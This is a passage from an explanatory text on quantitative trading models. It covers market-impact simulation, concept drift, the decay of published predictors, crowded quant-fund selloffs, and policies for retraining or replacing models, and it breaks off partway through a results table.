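Profit is highest for an order of about $5.6 million, where the cost of price impact equals two-thirds of the gain. Above about $12.7 million, the trade loses money. These figures exclude the spread and fees, and apply only if the price recovers fully between the purchase and the sale. A partial recovery would make the round trip cheaper, because the trader would sell at a price still raised by the purchase. The impact constant matters even more, since the most profitable order would be four times as large if the constant were 0.5.

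### Simulators that respond

A replay of recorded orders can account for the worse prices a large order gets as it uses up the displayed shares, but the recorded orders that follow do not react to it. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) contrasts this with simulators such as ABIDES, in which programs representing other traders can respond to the strategy's orders. According to *LOB-Bench* (2025), such simulators are notoriously hard to calibrate. Some researchers therefore train neural networks on recorded order messages and use them to simulate the rest of the market.

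*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* uses a simpler simulator, in which the chance of each new order, cancellation or trade depends on the spread and on the imbalance between the best bid and ask. The paper estimates those chances from two years of data and compares the simulated mix of events, level of activity and volatility with the real market's.

In the basic version, the simulated book did not react to a large order once it was complete, which was a serious flaw. An extended version keeps a running total of recent purchases and sales, giving older trades gradually less weight, and uses it to make later trades more likely to push the price back. During a large purchase, the price now rises steeply at first and then more slowly, and it partly falls back afterwards, as in real markets. But the extension was designed to produce this pattern, so reproducing it is weaker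 evidence than predicting the effect of real orders would be.

A simulator that generates realistic-looking data may still respond unrealistically to a trader's orders. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this response by inserting metaorders, each made up of 100 small market orders, into markets generated by five neural networks for five Nasdaq stocks. They ran each test with purchases and with sales so that any drift in price would cancel out. They also repeated it with the inserted orders hidden from the network, which left only the mechanical effect of removing shares from the book. In all 25 combinations of network and stock, the impact was at least three times as large when the network could see the orders.

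The networks had thus learned to react to orders, but not as real markets do. Their exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21 instead of about 0.5. With an exponent of 0.9, an order four times as large has about 3.5 times the impact instead of twice. For the chipmaker AMD, the constants were between 2.2 and 8.6, compared with about 0.5 in the real-market studies that Nigmatulin and colleagues use for comparison. In real markets, impact falls to between a half and two-thirds of its peak after the order ends, but none of the networks showed a credible decline. As a control, Nigmatulin and colleagues also replayed the historical data unchanged, and this showed no impact.

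Testing by replay would therefore overstate how much a strategy can trade, while these networks would make large orders look too expensive. The networks that best imitated ordinary market data did not reliably produce the most realistic market impact, and for some stocks the ranking was nearly reversed. *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* (2025) also includes market impact in its validation tests, alongside the usual order-book statistics.

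A trading firm could test a simulator more directly by sending small real orders regardless of any forecast, as Albers and colleagues did, and running the same orders through the simulator. The real and simulated orders should fill about equally often, and prices should move similarly after them. This would check the simulated fills but reveal little about the impact of large orders. To check that, the firm needs records of large orders it has already traded.

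## How market data change and what that does to a trained model

A trading system can lose money when the market no longer behaves as it did in the training data, even if the system has a clean backtest, low latency and realistic fills. The size of the loss depends on what has changed.

### Changed inputs and changed relations

Let x stand for a model's inputs and y for the outcome it predicts. The probability of meeting a particular pair splits into two factors:

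P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Covariate shift changes how often each input occurs, P(x), but not how likely each outcome is given that input, P(y | x). Concept drift changes P(y | x), which is what the model has learned.

A simple momentum rule buys a share for a day after it has risen and bets against it for a day after it has fallen. Suppose today's return equals 0.1 times yesterday's plus random noise, and daily volatility, the standard deviation of returns, is 1%. If returns are normally distributed, the average daily move is about 0.8% in size, so the rule gains about 8 basis points a day before costs, for an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.3.

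If volatility triples to 3% while the factor of 0.1 stays the same, the gain and the risk both triple. A trader who then cuts the position to a third of its size is back at 8 basis points and a ratio of 1.3.

The model's inputs need rescaling too. In the calm market, a 1% rise is one standard deviation, and another rise follows it 54% of the time. The same rise is only a third of a standard deviation in the turbulent market, where another rise follows 51% of the time. With raw returns as inputs, the relation appears to have changed. But if the developer divides each return by recent volatility, another rise follows a one-standard-deviation rise 54% of the time in both markets. Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept drift therefore depends partly on how the developer expresses the inputs.

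Rescaling does not help when the factor changes sign:

| Market | Daily volatility | Factor on yesterday's return | Daily gain after rescaling (basis points) | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1% | +0.1 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Turbulent | 3% | +0.1 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Reversing | 1% | −0.1 | −8 | −1.3 |

The reversing market is also harder to notice than the turbulent one, because its returns are as large as in the calm market and just as often positive. Only the relation between one day's return and the next is different. A model trained on equal amounts of calm and reversing data would learn no relation, so a longer history does not always help.

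### What causes the change

A new exchange rule can change market data overnight. In 2001, US stock exchanges finished switching from prices in sixteenths of a dollar to prices in cents, which cut the smallest possible spread from 6.25 cents to 1 cent. Models trained to earn the old spread were immediately out of date.

New participants usually change a market gradually. Currency arbitrages on EBS, for example, became shorter over about ten years as banks connected their computers.

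*ProteuS* (Suárez-Cetrulo, Cervantes and Quintana, 2025) describes research in which markets move between distinct regimes, driven by forces such as inflation, and old regimes can return. If one does, data from its last appearance may be more useful than data from last month.

A strategy can also weaken the pattern it exploits. If a model buys shares that react slowly to good news, its purchases make the price react sooner, and imitators speed this up further. Later trades then gain less from the rise.

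Several causes often act at once. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a rule that buys yesterday's worst-performing US shares and bets against the best, with positions proportional to how far each share's return was from the average. This is the opposite of the momentum rule above. Its profitability declined year after year from 1998 to 2007. They list competition, better technology, pricing in cents, fewer orders from private investors and lower volatility as reasons for the wider decline in such strategies, but do not estimate how much each contributed.

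### What publication does to a predictor

Published trading signals offer a way to measure the market's response because each has two useful dates, the month the researchers' data ended and the month the journal published the result. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) used these dates to separate luck in the original research from the effect of investors who read it.

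They collected 97 characteristics that studies had linked to later share returns, such as a company's size or its recent price rise. For each one, they simulated buying the fifth of stocks with the most promising values and betting against the fifth with the least promising.

| Period | Average length (months) | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study's data | 323 | 0.582% | |
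| Between end of data and publication | 56 | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 | 0.264% | 58% |

The estimated falls come from a regression that compares each predictor's returns with its own earlier returns, so they differ slightly from the falls in the raw averages, which are 31% and 55%.

If a predictor looked good only by luck, its returns should fall as soon as the original data end, before most investors have heard of it. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% drop in returns over that period as an upper limit on the effect of luck and selection. The true effect may be smaller, because some traders probably read the research before publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points of the decline to investors trading on the published result.

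Trading became cheaper over these decades, which could have reduced the returns of every predictor, published or not. To account for this, McLean and Pontiff compared predictors within the same month. In that comparison, monthly returns fell by 17.9 basis points before publication and 31.0 after it, or 31% and 53% of the original return. The gap between the two falls shrinks from 18.7 basis points to 13.1, so a general trend may explain some of the apparent publication effect, but most of it remains.

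Other changes suggest that investors were responding to the research. After publication, trading in the affected stocks increased, and so did short selling of the stocks predicted to do poorly. Returns fell less for predictors that rely on risky or expensive-to-trade stocks, which competitors have less reason to trade.

Returns stayed about the same in the first year after the original data ended and fell only later. This fits poorly with luck as the cause of the early decline, because a decline caused by luck should have started immediately. But estimates for single years are imprecise, and McLean and Pontiff advise caution in reading them.

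They also found that after a predictor was published, its returns moved more closely with those of other published predictors and less closely with those of unpublished ones. One would expect this if the same investors were trading all the published signals.

### Crowded strategies sold together

Investors who follow the same signals hold many of the same shares, so one investor's forced sale causes losses for the others. Khandani and Lo argue that this happened in the week of 6 August 2007. The funds that lost most were market-neutral, meaning they held some shares and sold others short in roughly equal amounts, so a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect on them.

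These funds lost heavily on Tuesday and Wednesday, although the market hardly moved. Their losses continued on Thursday, when the S&P 500 fell by nearly 3%. Much of the movement reversed on Friday, but many funds had already reduced their positions and missed part of the recovery. The press reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30% for some of the industry's most consistently profitable funds.

Borrowing makes such losses spread. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, holds $400 million of shares and has sold another $400 million short. A second fund with the same positions has to close them quickly. Its sales push the first fund's holdings down by 1%, and its purchases push the shorted shares up by 1%. The first fund loses $4 million on each side, a total of 8% of its money, even if the market average has not changed. It now has $92 million supporting $800 million of positions.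 To return to its original ratio of eight to one, it has to close $64 million of them, which moves the same prices further.

Khandani and Lo suggest that the first sale came from a fund or a bank's trading desk that needed cash because of losses elsewhere, perhaps on mortgage-related investments. They had no access to any fund's positions and call this explanation tentative. The Friday rebound supports their hypotheses, since prices should recover after a forced sale but not after bad news about the companies.

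In a later paper, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction data to simulate a high-frequency market-making strategy, which lost money during that week but was profitable before and after it. They conclude that many investors were reducing their positions while market makers withdrew capital. They also date the main sale more precisely, to between the opening and 1 p.m. on Monday 6 August, after a smaller sale on the morning of 1 August.

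In the momentum example, the relation between signals and returns changed sign for a few days and then changed back. A model retrained on that week alone would have learned to trade against its usual signals just before they began to work again.

The losses of summer 2025 built up more slowly. According to MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* (2025), Goldman Sachs estimated that quantitative equity funds lost 4.2% from June to late July, while US shares rose by about 8%. Shares that many traders had bet against did well, but shares in profitable companies did badly and recent winners lagged.

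MSCI, which sells risk models, found that these effects reinforced each other. Among the most heavily shorted fifth of stocks, the volatile ones rose by more than the separate effects of shorting and volatility would predict. A fund whose risk model added the two effects would have underestimated its possible loss. Shares at the extremes of several crowded signals also began to move less closely together, which suggests that funds were closing shared positions. MSCI had no data on the funds' holdings, so crowding is a plausible but unproven explanation.

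Losses varied between firms. Hedgeweek (2025), citing Business Insider, reported that Renaissance Technologies' institutional equities fund fell 5.1% in July. Qube Research & Technologies' flagship fund fell 4.5%, according to Hedgeweek. Both funds were still ahead for the year. Hedgeweek also reported that systematic funds regained about 30% of the month's losses in the last week of July.

In 2026 the crowded positions were largely in companies linked to AI. Systematic funds' return for the year to date fell from 14.4% on 22 June to 10.8% in early July, as Mackenzie and Cooper reported in *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*. In October, systematic funds lost 3.6% and funds run by human stock pickers lost 3.5%, according to Goldman Sachs data in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*. It was the first month in which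 both groups lost more than 3% since Goldman began tracking them in 2016.

Market-neutral funds lost money too, an average of 2.48% in October compared with 0.87% for the S&P 500, according to preliminary figures in Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*. Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026) reports that market-neutral quantitative strategies in China lost 3% to 5%, and that all six types of strategy that only buy shares lost more than 10%. Those six types trailed their benchmarks by at most 4.4 percentage points, so most of their losses came from the falling Chinese market.

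Different kinds of fund also began to lose money on the same days. Stock-picking, systematic and multi-strategy funds each fell by more than 0.8% on three days in 2026, according to Goldman data in *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). That had not happened between the start of the Covid pandemic and the end of 2025. Trend-following funds, which usually trade futures across many markets, had their worst week in two years in late October, Reuters reported. In November, hedge funds as a whole fell by more than 3% in one week, according to Hedgeweek.

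These figures show that a backtest of one fund in isolation leaves out a major risk, because the fund's results also depend on what other funds hold and how much they have borrowed. The figures do not show that machine-learning models failed in a way specific to them, since "systematic" covers simple fixed rules as well as learned models, and human stock pickers lost almost as much in October.

### Order-book models on newer data

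Tests of trained models on data from different years seem to offer more direct evidence of drift. In *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction*, Prata, Masi and colleagues (2023) used a testing framework called LOBCAST to compare 15 neural networks that predict whether a price will rise, fall or stay about the same. All 15 were originally tested on FI-2010, a public dataset covering five Finnish companies over ten trading days in June 2010.

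Prata and colleagues first tried to reproduce the published results on the Finnish data. They then trained and tested the networks on six Nasdaq stocks, using ten trading days from July 2021 and ten from February 2022. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a model's predictions that were right with the share of actual moves it identified. The last row averages the scores of all 15 networks.

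| Network | Original paper | Finnish data, rerun | Nasdaq 2021 | Nasdaq 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BINCTABL | 80.1 | 82.6 | 61.2 | 59.2 |
| DeepLOB | 78.9 | 71.4 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| TransLOB | 87.3 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 50.4 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 51.8 | 48.0 | 55.5 | 53.1 |
| Average | 67.5 | 61.8 | 57.6 | 55.8 |

About half of the average fall occurred on the Finnish data, where a change in the market could not have caused it. TransLOB lost 28 points on that data and fewer than two more on the 2021 data. Missing code and undisclosed settings may explain some of the failures to reproduce results. Prata and colleagues also gave four networks fewer inputs than they had in the original papers.

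Simple drift doesn't explain the rest of the fall either, because each network was trained on the new data before its test. Prata and colleagues suggest that Nasdaq is a more efficient market and therefore harder to predict, and that researchers had adapted the best networks too closely to one small dataset. Both explanations are plausible. Missing code can't easily explain BINCTABL's fall of 21 points, because its earlier result had been reproduced successfully. But the six best networks on the Finnish data were also the six best in July 2021, so their designs had some real advantage. Six days of training data per period may also have been too few.

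The original test of one of these networks was more favourable. *DeepLOB* (2018) applied the trained network to five London stocks outside its training data, including HSBC and BP, and the network still predicted well. This suggests that it had not merely memorised its training stocks, but does not show that the relation it learned would last for years. The paper also describes the Finnish dataset as far too short to verify a model.

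### Market data with known changes

Real market data contain no record of when a relation changed. They also do not show how accurate a model would have been without the change, so a developer cannot be sure whether the model has recovered. *ProteuS* addresses this by generating artificial prices with changes at known times.

Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues started with four exchange-traded funds, which respectively hold US shares, preferred shares, US property companies and foreign bonds. They took 1,000 five-minute prices for each fund from January 2020, about 13 trading days, and fitted a statistical model to each fund's returns. The model predicts the next return from recent returns and errors, and sets that return's volatility from recent volatility. They then used each fitted model as a market regime.

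The simulation changes regime every 5,000 steps, or roughly every three months of trading. During a change, each return is a weighted average,

return = (1 − w) × return from old regime + w × return from new regime

where w rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. An abrupt change takes 100 steps, a little over a trading day, and a gradual one takes 1,000. The four regimes keep returning in varying order, so the data also contain recurring change. Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues produced 30 series of 1.5 million prices each, from which they calculated 18 common trading indicators.

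The regimes were hard to tell apart. A standard clustering method could not recover them, and they overlapped more in the artificial data than in the original prices. Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues regard this as a realistic challenge. The overlap could also make the test harder than a real market, so a method that fails on these data might still be useful.

Another weakness of the design is that its four regimes are four different investments during the same few weeks, whereas a trader usually deals with one investment whose behaviour changes. Averaging two returns also reduces volatility. If the two models are equally volatile and their random shocks are independent, volatility halfway through a change is about 29% below normal. A program might detect this artificial drop in volatility instead of the new regime.

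For now, the paper is useful because someone testing a method for detecting drift can compare each alarm with the true date of a change. The paper does not test any such method itself.

### Drift or overfitting

If a model does well on old data and badly on new data, the market may have changed (drift) or the model may have fitted noise in the old data (overfitting). Training on newer data can help with drift, while overfitting calls for a simpler model or a search over fewer candidates.

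Comparing the model's accuracy on four sets of data can help to separate them. The developer needs some days from the training period that the model has never used, with gaps around them to prevent leakage, as well as later data. The developer also trains a fresh copy of the model on part of the later data and tests it on the rest. These invented accuracies for up-or-down forecasts show what to look for:

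| What happened | Training days | Unused days, same period | Later days | Later days, fresh copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned noise | 70% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The relation changed to a new one | 58% | 56% | 48% | 56% |
| The relation disappeared | 58% | 56% | 50% | 50% |

Testing the model on unused days from the training period is most informative, because the market is the same and only the sample differs. A newly trained copy of the model shows whether the data still contain patterns it can learn. The LOBCAST comparison reports results for newly trained copies on Nasdaq data but not for the older Finnish models on later Finnish data, so it does not show how much the Finnish market drifted.

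If the developer keeps checking the unused days while choosing a model, those days become part of the selection process, as with any test set. The chosen model's accuracy could then drop on later data, just as it would if the relation had disappeared.

Some drift is clearly real because researchers measured it without fitting a predictive model. The faster disappearance of currency arbitrages and the smaller minimum spread are both changes in the market itself. McLean and Pontiff's results also point to real change, since more than half of the decline they estimate came after publication. But a changing market alone would not obviously explain why Quantopian strategies fell further short afterwards when their users had run more backtests, or why the most complex bank strategies lost more than the simplest.

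Overfitting and drift therefore each explain the decline of some models, and often both affect the same model. McLean and Pontiff's predictors came from peer-reviewed studies and used simple sorting rules, so luck probably contributes more to the backtest of a model chosen from thousands of versions than their 26% limit suggests. For such a model, overfitting is the better first guess, particularly if performance drops as soon as the training data end. A decline that begins after a rule change or the arrival of faster competitors is more likely to be drift.

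How well a developer can test these explanations depends on how often the model makes forecasts. Distinguishing 56% accuracy from a coin toss by two standard errors takes about 280 independent forecasts, which is more than a year of daily trading. At 52%, it takes 2,500 forecasts, or about ten years, and the market may well change again in that time. An order-book model makes thousands of forecasts a day, although many of them overlap, so its developer can often test the explanations within weeks.

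## When to retrain a model and when to replace it

When a model drifts, its developer can retrain it on newer data. The result depends on how far back the training data go, how often the developer retrains the model, and whether the new model is better than the one already trading.

### How much history to use

Suppose a developer wants to estimate a quantity that moves a little every day, such as a share's expected return, and can observe it only with noise. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, use a simple model of this problem. Each observation is the current value plus noise with variance r, and between observations the value takes a random step with variance q. If the developer averages the last n observations, the expected squared error of that average is about

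error ≈ r/n + qn/3

The first term shrinks as the noise averages out. The second grows because older observations miss the steps that came after them. The latest step is missing from all but one of the n observations and the earliest from only one, and the squares of these shares add up to about n/3. The error is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

best n = √(3r/q)

With r = 1 and q = 0.0003, the best window is 100 observations:

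| Window length | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0400 | 0.0025 | 0.0425 |
| 50 | 0.0200 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |
| 200 | 0.0050 | 0.0200 | 0.0250 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0400 | 0.0425 |

A window half or twice the best length raises the error by only 25%, so a rough estimate of the drift is enough to choose one. But even the lowest error may be large. If r = 1 stands for a daily volatility of 1%, the expected return moves by about 1.7 basis points a day, and the best window leaves a typical error of 14 basis points, compared with the 8 basis points a day that the momentum rule in the previous section earned.

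A fixed window also counts the 100th most recent observation fully and the 101st not at all. The estimate therefore jumps whenever an influential observation enters or leaves the window, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) points out. A crash can change a model's positions 100 days later, even if nothing new has happened. Weights that fade gradually avoid this, and Pesaran and colleagues show that they are close to optimal for this kind of drift. In the example, each observation should count about 98.3% as much as the next newer one, which lowers the error from 0.020 to 0.017.

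Real markets break the formula's assumptions. For instance, the daily changes in expected return may all go in one direction while competitors gradually copy a strategy. If the expected return falls by 1.7 basis points every day instead of moving at random, the drift term becomes about qn²/4 and the best window is the cube root of 2r/q, or 19 days instead of 100. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) derives the same kind of rule for drift that has a maximum size per period, with the best window proportional to that maximum raised to the power of −2/3.

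The change may also be sudden. Suppose a developer has 100 observations and the average shifted by half a standard deviation of the noise just before the last ten. Averaging all 100 gives a squared error of 0.21, averaging only the last ten gives 0.10, and using the optimal weights of Pesaran and colleagues gives 0.07. Those weights count each recent observation 23.5 times as much as an older one, but the 90 older ones still get 28% of the total weight because ten observations alone are too noisy. Calculating these weights requires the date and size of the shift. In tests on economic growth in nine countries, forecasts that relied on estimated dates did poorly.

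The developer rarely knows q, which can itself change. Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, show that when a relation changes smoothly, the best window grows with the two-thirds power of the sample size. They add that this is little practical help because the multiplier is unknown, so they estimate the forecast error for a range of windows and choose the window with the lowest estimate. Developers can also average the forecasts from several windows. Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast combination across estimation windows*, did this for weekly returns of 20 stock-index futures and got smaller errors than with some competing methods.

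### Complex models need longer windows

A flexible model has more parameters to estimate than a simple one, so it needs more data and a longer training window. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper limit on prediction error that has three parts: what the model is too simple to represent, the noise from limited data, and the largest difference between the present market and any period in the training window. A longer window reduces the noise but can include a period unlike the present. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid the error caused by that difference.

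One study compared a linear model trained on the latest 64 months of data with a random forest trained on all past data, using the returns of 17 US industries from 1990 to 2016. During each of the three recessions in the sample, the linear model predicted better in more than half of the industries.

Capponi and colleagues therefore choose the model and the window together. They compare candidates in pairs on recent data, choosing a separate comparison period for each pair because a short period is noisy and a long one may reflect market conditions that no longer hold. The chosen models had an out-of-sample R² of 0.049, 14% higher than with the best fixed window. The annual Sharpe ratio rose from about 1.04 to 1.14.

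These gains are modest. The R² compares the model with a forecast of zero, so a model that always predicted the long-run average return could also have a positive score. The results from the recessions do not support a simple rule of shortening the window in a crisis. In 1990 the procedure's R² was 0.027, the shortest window's was 0.009 and the long windows' were negative. But the best long window came close to the procedure in the other two recessions, with 0.117 against 0.125 in 2001 and 0.039 against 0.041 in 2008.

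### Schedules, triggers and continual updates

A model also ages between one training and the next. In the 100-day example, each day since the last training observation adds another q, or 0.0003, to the squared error. The average error therefore depends on how often the developer retrains:

| Retrained every | Average squared error | Increase over daily retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Trading day | 0.020 | |
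| Month (21 days) | 0.023 | 15% |
| Quarter (63 days) | 0.029 | 47% |
| Year (252 days) | 0.058 | 188% |

Label delay, the wait between a prediction and its outcome, has the same effect. If a model predicts returns over 20 trading days, the developer cannot train it on the outcome of today's forecast until those 20 days have passed. This delay adds 0.006 however often the developer retrains.

Retraining on a schedule is the simplest policy. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) contrasts it with informed retraining, which starts when a monitoring program detects a change. A developer can also update the model slightly after every outcome. Choosing the size of each update is still a choice of window, because it determines how quickly old data loses influence. In the example, correcting the estimate by 1.7% of each new forecast error produces exactly the fading weights described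 above.

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared retraining policies in 3,933 simulated runs. In each run, a linear classifier received a stream of cases whose correct answers changed abruptly, gradually or back and forth. A policy could retrain the model at most 5, 10 or 20 times per stream, and the old model stayed in use until the new one was ready.

When the model also updated after every case, the retraining policy hardly mattered. On synthetic data, accuracy after the change was between 77.1% and 77.4% for every policy, including never retraining. None of the 54 comparisons across all datasets met the standard for practical significance that Dasari set in advance, which required a difference of more than two percentage points.

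When the model stayed fixed between retrainings, the policies differed widely. These are the accuracies after the change on synthetic data:

| Retraining policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When recent errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When the ADWIN test finds a change in the errors | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
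| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Scheduled retraining clearly performed best under abrupt and gradual change. The two reactive policies performed best under recurring change, since a fixed schedule matches the switches only by luck, but their lead over scheduled retraining was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The threshold policy often failed because it used up its retrainings on false alarms. With fast retraining, it used an average of 11.7 before the change and none after it. With slower retraining, its accuracy after an abrupt change was 71.7% instead of 49.3%. The policy could not start a new retraining while another was running, and therefore had some left when the change came. ADWIN reacted to gradual change so rarely that it left most of its retrainings unused.

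The false alarms are unsurprising given the settings. The threshold was an error rate of 27% over the last 200 cases, and the normal error rate was 23.8%. An average over 200 cases has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so chance alone would often push it past the threshold. A higher threshold or a longer average might have worked much better. The fixed number of retrainings also made false alarms more harmful than usual, because each one used up a retraining. A firm that can retrain a small model every night would not run out.

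Dasari used synthetic data, network intrusion records and loan default records, none of it from a market, and the linear model received each correct answer immediately. The changes in the data were also far larger than most traders would see. Without retraining or updates, accuracy on the intrusion data fell to 28.7%, worse than guessing between two answers. A drop from 56% to 50% in a market model's accuracy is much harder for a retraining trigger to detect, and each market outcome gives an updating model much less information. Scheduled retraining is a reasonable default for a model that does not update itself, but the claim that continual updates make retraining unnecessary needs testing on market data.

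Retraining can also be too slow for its schedule. In Dasari's simulation, retraining took 520 steps but was due every 500, so the system had to skip every second retraining. A trading firm can check for this by comparing the time from the start of training to deployment with the interval between scheduled retrainings.

### A trial before replacement

A newly trained model may be worse than the one it would replace, especially if the old one has kept learning. Dutta (2026), in *Train Often, Deploy Selectively*, proposes a test called Shadow Before Swap. It compares the incumbent, the model now in use, with a challenger, the newly trained model that might replace it:

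1. On a scheduled date, the system clones the incumbent, including its current input scaling and its record of forecasts still awaiting outcomes.
2. It refits the clone on the preceding 28 days, using 21 days for training and seven to decide when to stop. The clone is now the challenger.
3. For the next week, both models make forecasts from the same data and continue to learn from the outcomes. This is a shadow trial, so only the incumbent's forecasts are put to use.
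4. Once the outcomes are known, the system promotes the challenger if its average log loss is at least 0.0001 lower. Otherwise, it discards the challenger. The winner becomes the starting point for the next clone.

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to what happened, so lower is better. The models predicted whether, over the next five minutes, a cryptocurrency's price would rise by more than 5 basis points, fall by more than 5 or do neither. Guessing one-third for each outcome gives a log loss of 1.099.

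Dutta replayed 48 weeks of Binance futures data, from August 2025 to July 2026. The data covered eight cryptocurrencies and two types of contract, and each model ran with three random seeds. Dutta had chosen the promotion threshold on earlier data. The system promoted 114 of 528 challengers, or about 22%, and had a lower log loss than all three alternatives:

| Alternative | What it does | Reduction in log loss |
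|---|---|---|
| Calendar replacement | Installs every refitted model immediately | 0.15% |
| Automatic promotion | Waits a week, then installs every challenger | 0.08% |
| Maintenance only | Keeps updating the incumbent but never refits it | 0.04% |

About half of the advantage over calendar replacement came from waiting a week, which automatic promotion also does. The rest came from rejecting weak challengers. In the second part of the data, the model that did better in the trial also did better over the next three weeks 74% of the time.

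The gains were small but fairly consistent across weeks and seeds. The model typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 34.54%, compared with about 34.49% under calendar replacement and 33.33% for guessing. Its skill, meaning its improvement over guessing, was about 5% higher than with calendar replacement and about 1% higher than with maintenance only.

Dutta did not measure trading profit and says that doing so would require assumptions about costs, fills and market impact. A rough calculation suggests that the effect on profit would be small. Among the 5% of forecasts with the highest confidence, the trial produced about 200 more correct forecasts per million opportunities than calendar replacement did, which raises accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. If a correct trade gains 10 basis points and a wrong one loses 10, the improvement is worth 0.08 basis points per trade. Even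 at Binance's lowest fees, as Albers and colleagues reported them, buying and selling with market orders costs 3 basis points.

The shadow trial is easier to justify as protection against a bad model. In another test, Dutta used a type of neural network that did not suit the refitting procedure. The refitted networks did well on validation data but failed on the following week's data. Calendar replacement ended with a log loss of 12.7 and automatic promotion with 15.9, equivalent to giving the actual outcome a typical probability of about three in a million or less. The shadow trial rejected 236 of 240 challengers and kept the log loss at 1.071, almost the same as never refitting. In the main test, the trial would also leave a firm with 414 fewer model changes to check and supervise, though the firm would still have to train and run every challenger.

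A week is long enough for this trial because the models make a forecast every 30 seconds. Even the forecasts whose five-minute periods do not overlap provide about 2,000 outcomes a week for each contract. A model that predicts one share's return once a day would need eight years to collect as many. Comparing both models on the same days removes some of the noise, and forecasting many shares provides more data, but replacing a model that forecasts infrequently will still require a much longer trial or a decision based on weaker evidence. During a longer trial, an incumbent that has stopped working would continue to trade.

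### Forgetting and unstable updates

With the fading weights in the example, an observation loses half its influence in 40 trading days, so after 250 days in a new market regime, data from the old one have only about 1% of the weight. This is useful if the old regime never returns, but if it does, the model has to relearn it while losing money.

Replay can reduce forgetting in a neural network by mixing older examples into each update. Elastic weight consolidation can also reduce it, by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data. *HQNN-CL* (2026) combines the two methods in a model of four stocks and reports that later training changed its performance on earlier periods by 0.0000 for every stock. Further training nearly always changes a network's errors at least slightly, so four exact zeros are more likely to result from how the paper calculated the measure than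 from a complete absence of forgetting. Preserving old knowledge can also do harm, because the model may keep trading on a relation that no longer holds.

Frequent updates have the opposite problem, because they make the model follow noise. Each day, a 100-day average gains one observation and drops another, which typically changes the estimate by 1.4 basis points if daily volatility is 1%. With a 19-day window, the typical change is 7.4 basis points. If position sizes are proportional to the estimate, the shorter window leads to about five times as much trading for this reason alone, so a more accurate forecast can earn less after costs. A comparison of retraining policies should therefore include the cost of the trades each policy causes and the cost of moving from the incumbent's positions to the challenger's.

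### Methods that learn how to adapt

In *DoubleAdapt*, Zhao, Kong and Shen (2023) tried to make updates less sensitive to noise by training a system to adapt both the data and the forecasting model. One part adjusts recent data to resemble what is likely to come next, for example by shrinking returns that look like an overreaction. The other learns starting weights from which the model can adjust quickly without fitting the latest data too closely. After the outcomes arrive, the system changes both parts to reduce its forecast error.

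They tested it on two groups of Chinese shares, the 300 largest and the next 500, from January 2017 to July 2020. In these results for one type of neural network, the correlation is between forecast and actual returns across shares on the same day, and the yearly return is in excess of the benchmark:

| Method | Correlation, largest 300 | Excess return | Correlation, next 500 | Excess return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
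| Full retraining | 0.063 | 9.3% | 0.067 | 12.0% |
| Simple updates on new data | 0.063 | 11.7% | 0.064 | 16.3% |
| DoubleAdapt | 0.069 | 13.0% | 0.069 | 17.5% |

DoubleAdapt had the highest return for all four types of network and both groups of shares. But most of the gain in this table came from simple updates, which raised returns even where their forecasts had a lower correlation. Full retraining may also have been at a disadvantage because, as Zhao and colleagues note, it usually sets aside the most recent data for validation and never trains on them. They suggest adding a full retraining about once a year to counter forgetting, but did not test the combination. The returns come from a backtest, and the test period ended more than six years ago.

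More recent work often leaves most of the trained model unchanged. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) distinguishes online forecasting, which trains the forecaster as data arrive, from test-time adaptation, which adds small adjustments to a fixed forecaster. *Online time series prediction using feature adjustment* (2025) proposes correcting the features a network computes, on the view that drift often comes from a few hidden factors.

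Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*, tested two such adjustments on market data. Their network predicted whether two US stock funds and the euro–dollar rate would rise or fall the next day. The lighter method only recalculates the averages and variances the network uses to rescale its internal values. The stronger one also trains the settings that control this rescaling, with the aim of making forecasts more confident and less sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Neither needs to know the outcomes, so label delay does not affect them. These are the accuracies from 2020 to 2025:

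| Method | S&P 500 fund | Nasdaq-100 fund | Euro–dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
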